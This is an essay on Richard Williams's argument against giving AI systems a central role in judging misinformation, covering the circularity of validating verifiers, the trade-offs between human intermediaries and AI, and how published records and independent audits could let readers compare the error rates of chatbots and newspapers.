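Richard Williams argues in *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* that societies shouldn't give AI systems a central role in deciding what counts as misinformation. His main argument is that their developers face a circular problem. To know that the claims a system flags are misinformation, they must know that its method is reliable, but to know that, they must already know that the claims are misinformation.

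Developers might try to avoid this circularity by testing verifiers against expert consensus. Williams replies that experts sometimes agree for practical reasons, and that consensus can change. The safest examples of consensus, such as the structure of DNA, are rarely disputed politically, so a verifier could get all of them right and still be unreliable about disputed claims.

Williams would rather rely on journalists, podcasters, campaign groups and other people who pass on information from experts to the public and know their audiences. A slogan like "killer vaccine" draws on real reports of deaths after vaccination, although the vaccine didn't necessarily cause those deaths. A "false" label doesn't explain why the slogan appeals to particular people or where it misleads them, but someone they already listen to might. Human intermediaries also have rivals who want to expose their mistakes.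 Williams would let AI take part as one more fallible intermediary, but not as the judge of the others.

Williams's circle, like Levy's objection to Goldman, is a bigger problem for disputed claims about vaccines than for claims whose outcomes anyone can see, such as whether a library opened on Monday. A good record on the second kind of claim proves little about the first. Williams's argument also applies mainly to systems that remove posts or make them harder to find. A chatbot that answers a question about a post leaves the post in place, and other people can still dispute the answer. In practice few will, because half of Grok's replies get 20 views or fewer.

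Williams himself raises the strongest reply, which he calls the symmetry problem. Bad intermediaries can imitate whatever good ones do to earn an audience's trust. Alex Jones knew his listeners well, told them a story that suited them and gave them something to look up. So winning an audience shows only that someone is persuasive. The philosopher Paul Thagard would exclude the worst intermediaries, and Williams considers using expert consensus to identify them. But he concludes that there is usually no neutral way to tell good intermediaries from bad ones, and that pretending otherwise would be worse than admitting it.

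That is a good reason not to let one company's AI silence everyone else, but it doesn't help a reader decide whom to believe. Published records would help her with at least some claims, and they could cover people as well as machines. If three newspapers and two chatbots had made checkable claims about the council for a year, she could compare their error rates without giving any of them power over the others. Williams's rivals would also help, because each would have a reason to look for mistakes in the others' records.

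### Who checks the auditor?

A reader who relies on an audit has to trust the auditor. If a second auditor checks the first, the reader has to trust the second, and so on. But checking an audit can be much easier than carrying one out, so a second auditor can help without being more trustworthy than the first.

Suppose an auditor publishes 400 claims, along with the verifier's verdicts, the auditor's scores and the evidence for each score. If 10% of the scores are wrong, someone who rechecks 20 of them at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. With 30, the chance is 96%. Honest auditors make mistakes too, so one error doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to check more scores. The reader doesn't have to recheck the scores herself. Her trust is reasonable if she knows that other people can, that some of them would like to embarrass the auditor, and that they could publish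 what they found.

Rechecking an auditor's scores won't reveal a biased choice of claims, because the auditor could score every answer correctly but test only claims that suit one company or party. Critics can run the same test on claims of their own, but only if the company gives them access too. This is a good reason for companies not to limit access to a single approved auditor.

Several auditors, like several verifiers, give much better protection than one only if they don't share weaknesses. For example, they might all use the same questions. Another shared weakness is that platforms pay for their own audits under the Digital Services Act, so every auditor has some reason to keep the client happy.

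None of this will persuade someone who thinks the evidence itself is fabricated. As Levy pointed out about Goldman's criteria, such checks extend the trust people already have. Auditors can reach more people if they include many claims that opponents agree on, such as the result of an election that the loser has conceded. A verifier that does badly on those claims has failed by everyone's standards, but one that does well may still be unreliable on the questions that divide people most.
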